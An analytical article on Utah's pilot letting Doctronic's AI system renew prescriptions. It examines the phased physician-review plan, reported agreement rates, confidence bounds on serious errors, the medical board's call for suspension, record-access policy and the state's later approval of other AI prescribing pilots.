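| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has issued the renewal |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

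Each group of medicines now advances to the next stage separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has approved the move. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule. News reports disagree about the 250 threshold. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a review of 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, whereas the signed agreement counts 250 patients in total.

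The new rule is much safer because, under the old one, Doctronic could have reached phase two with hundreds of renewals for blood pressure pills and almost none for blood thinners. The signed list sorts its medicines into nine classes. If the new rule uses those classes as its groups, phase one now requires 2,250 prescriptions, including 250 for blood thinners, though some of those could be for aspirin, which is in the same class.

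The agreement requires doctors to review every decision in phase two and allows sampling only in phase three. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that 10% sampling would follow the first reviews. With a 10% sample, a wrong renewal in phase two would have a 90% chance of not being reviewed.

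The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but not the figures it must reach, so outsiders can't tell which results would count as a pass. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a pilot ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances. The agreement also has no rule for moving the pilot back a phase. The state can demand a plan for fixing a problem or end the pilot at any time, but a moderate problem may need a response between those two.

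The plan has no shadow mode either. Doctronic could have run the system on a clinic's old renewal requests, with the patients' full records, and compared its decisions with the doctors'. Its main evidence before the launch came from a different task, urgent care. Company scientists studied 500 consultations and found that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis in 81%. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

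### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The table applies the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| What the system did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | The first doctor agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
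| | The first wanted more information, but a second was satisfied (6%) | 43 |
| | Neither was satisfied (3%) | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor (28%) | The doctor agreed that it needed one (69% of these) | 193 |
| | The doctor found this too cautious (31%) | 87 |

The first two rows add up to the 97% of recommended renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate. This figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the cases that the first had approved, and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals.

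In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Ordinary differences between doctors probably explain some of the disagreement. If they explained all of it, second doctors should have wanted more information in about 9% of the questioned cases, the same rate as first doctors across all cases, but they wanted it in about a third. Some of these renewals probably lacked something important, though a second doctor who knew that a colleague had questioned the case may have been more inclined to agree with that colleague.

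Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They clearly didn't approve everything, but they work for a company that benefits from a high agreement rate. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned in May that doctors under pressure to approve AI recommendations quickly may supervise the AI only in name. The agreement doesn't call for planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

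The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information that the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and both doctors could agree on the wrong renewal. The agreement rate is a fairly good measure of whether the system draws the same conclusions as doctors from the same facts, but it doesn't measure whether those facts are accurate and complete.

The state has started an independent evaluation, which should provide better evidence, but the state's FAQ contained no findings from it in late November. An evaluation that only confirms Doctronic's numbers would not solve the problem of missing facts.

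The cautious escalations create a different risk because Doctronic may later reduce them. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state welcomes the caution for now. If Doctronic does tune the system, the additional approvals will come from cases that the current version escalates, so the 91% agreement rate won't apply to them. Its agreement with the state doesn't require a return to phase one after such a change. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has similarly warned that companies may change a tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

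### What the sample shows about serious harm

The reported results don't include the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. With 100 recommended renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the interval would be about 89% to 93%.

For serious harm, the number of cases matters even more. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had also analysed the cases in which doctors disagreed with the system and rated them as no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. The rule of three (3/*n*) gives these 95% upper bounds on the rate of serious errors:

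| Renewals without a serious error | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (the threshold for one group of medicines) | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (one for each patient in phases one and two, as signed) | 1 in 417 |
| 2,250 (the threshold for nine groups together) | 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The pooled figure of 1 in 750 is weak evidence about blood thinners, for which the bound would be at best 1 in 83. If one blood-thinner renewal in 1,000 led to a serious bleed, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 renewals.

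These bounds are also optimistic. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, says many patients quickly come back to renew a second or third medicine. Anything the patient left out the first time is missing from those renewals too, so they aren't independent trials. In phase one, doctors can also stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a lack of harm is evidence about the system and the doctors together. To learn how the system would do alone, the reviewers have to count the recommendations that would have caused serious harm.

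After phase one, the pilot needs a way to detect harm that appears weeks after a renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome it becomes aware of, but not to contact every patient and ask. With a short follow-up call to each patient after 30 days, an absence of reports would be much stronger evidence that the renewals were safe. If doctors review only 5% of renewals in phase three, they will see an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals only about once in every 20,000 renewals. By then, it will have affected about 20 patients.

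### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because the dose may need to change or the patient may have developed side effects. Without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

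The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), points out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It adds that several medical professionals examined the plan before launch and that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next. The state also invited the board to review the pilot's data.

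This is a good answer for phase one, when a patient gets a doctor's decision either way. It doesn't settle whether the system should later renew prescriptions before a doctor has looked at them. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in June to any such renewal. Under that standard, the pilot could never leave phase one and would save doctors much less time.

The board has a stronger case that the state should have consulted it earlier. After board members and others raised concerns, the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The doctors and pharmacists who checked the list before the launch had left it in. Asking the board earlier would have taken little effort and might have caught this. The state has since formed a working group with the board, which now sees new proposals before the state approves them.

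### The dispute over patient records

Critics of the pilot also object that the system isn't required to see a patient's health record. Surescripts shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed, but not lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital notes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the full record.

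The office accepts that such records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which the pilot's patients need. But it notes that many ordinary renewals happen without them. Telehealth doctors often have no earlier records, and busy clinics may approve refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Strictly requiring records would also exclude some of the people the pilot might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

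The office considered three options:

- **Require** either the patient's record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Recommend** sharing the record or booking the appointment, and record why patients decline.
- **Keep** the existing terms.

The office chose the second. One of its main reasons, that the list already leaves out the medicines for which full records matter most, is weak. The office's own examples of useful lab results include kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins, and metformin and five statins are on the signed list. The office also relies on the phase-one reviews by doctors, which will end if the pilot succeeds.

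The comparison with ordinary care is a better argument, because patients need the system to be at least as safe as the service they would otherwise use. But the pilot can't establish this, because the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way. Without one, the benefits are also harder to measure. The memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, so faster renewals could plausibly save lives. At its three-month update, however, the office had no robust evidence of any benefit and had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

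The chosen option could at least test how much the records matter. When a patient agrees to share a record, the system could decide first without it and then with it. Counting how often the answer changes would reveal errors that reviewers can't see in the system's notes. Patients who share their records may differ from those who decline, so the result would be a rough guide for the others.

The memo also proposes extra safeguards for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and patients would need current lab results on file and a doctor's visit at about day 90. The memo doesn't name ticagrelor, a similar drug on the signed list.

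Doctronic's public terms of service claimed that the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Liability matters for safety as well as compensation because it gives Doctronic more reason to look for errors.

### Where the pilot stands, and the October expansion

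In July, according to Perrone, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, and as of late November the state's FAQ didn't mention a move to phase two. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026. It is probably continuing, because the FAQ still describes it in the present tense, but the FAQ doesn't mention an extension, which would require a decision by the office.

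Meanwhile, the state has approved other systems. Legion Health's pilot renews psychiatric medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more that the state had added by October:

| Company | What its system may do | Status on 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Issue first prescriptions and refills of acne treatments that adults apply to the skin | Under way |
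| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Not begun |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women | Not begun |

Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it can start a treatment. It works from photos of the face and structured clinical data, and chooses only from treatments approved in advance. It can't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

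Prescribing an acne cream for the first time is probably safer than renewing a blood thinner for another 90 days. A doctor can also look at the same photos as Nolla's system, so the review should test its decisions better than Doctronic's reviews test for facts missing from a patient's history. The thresholds are low, though. With no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.5% after all 600. Those bounds may be acceptable for mild acne but would not be for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, which is relevant but comes from the company.

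State approval may not be enough for any of these systems. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. In July, the US Food and Drug Administration told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

Utah expanded the program in October with little evidence that Doctronic's pilot had produced benefits. Doctronic had no published approval for phase two, and the state had published no findings from the independent evaluation. The state can reasonably reply that each new system starts under supervision and has to build its own record. Waiting for Doctronic's pilot to finish would also have taught the state little about acne. The state has been more careful about granting autonomy than about adding pilots,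 since it apparently kept Doctronic in phase one longer than the company expected.

More pilots still mean more reports to audit, and the slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. The state now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals before approval. Among the systems already approved, Nolla will begin prescribing without a doctor's prior review after only 100 patients. The state should publish the required agreement rates and the number of cases before any approved system reaches that stage.
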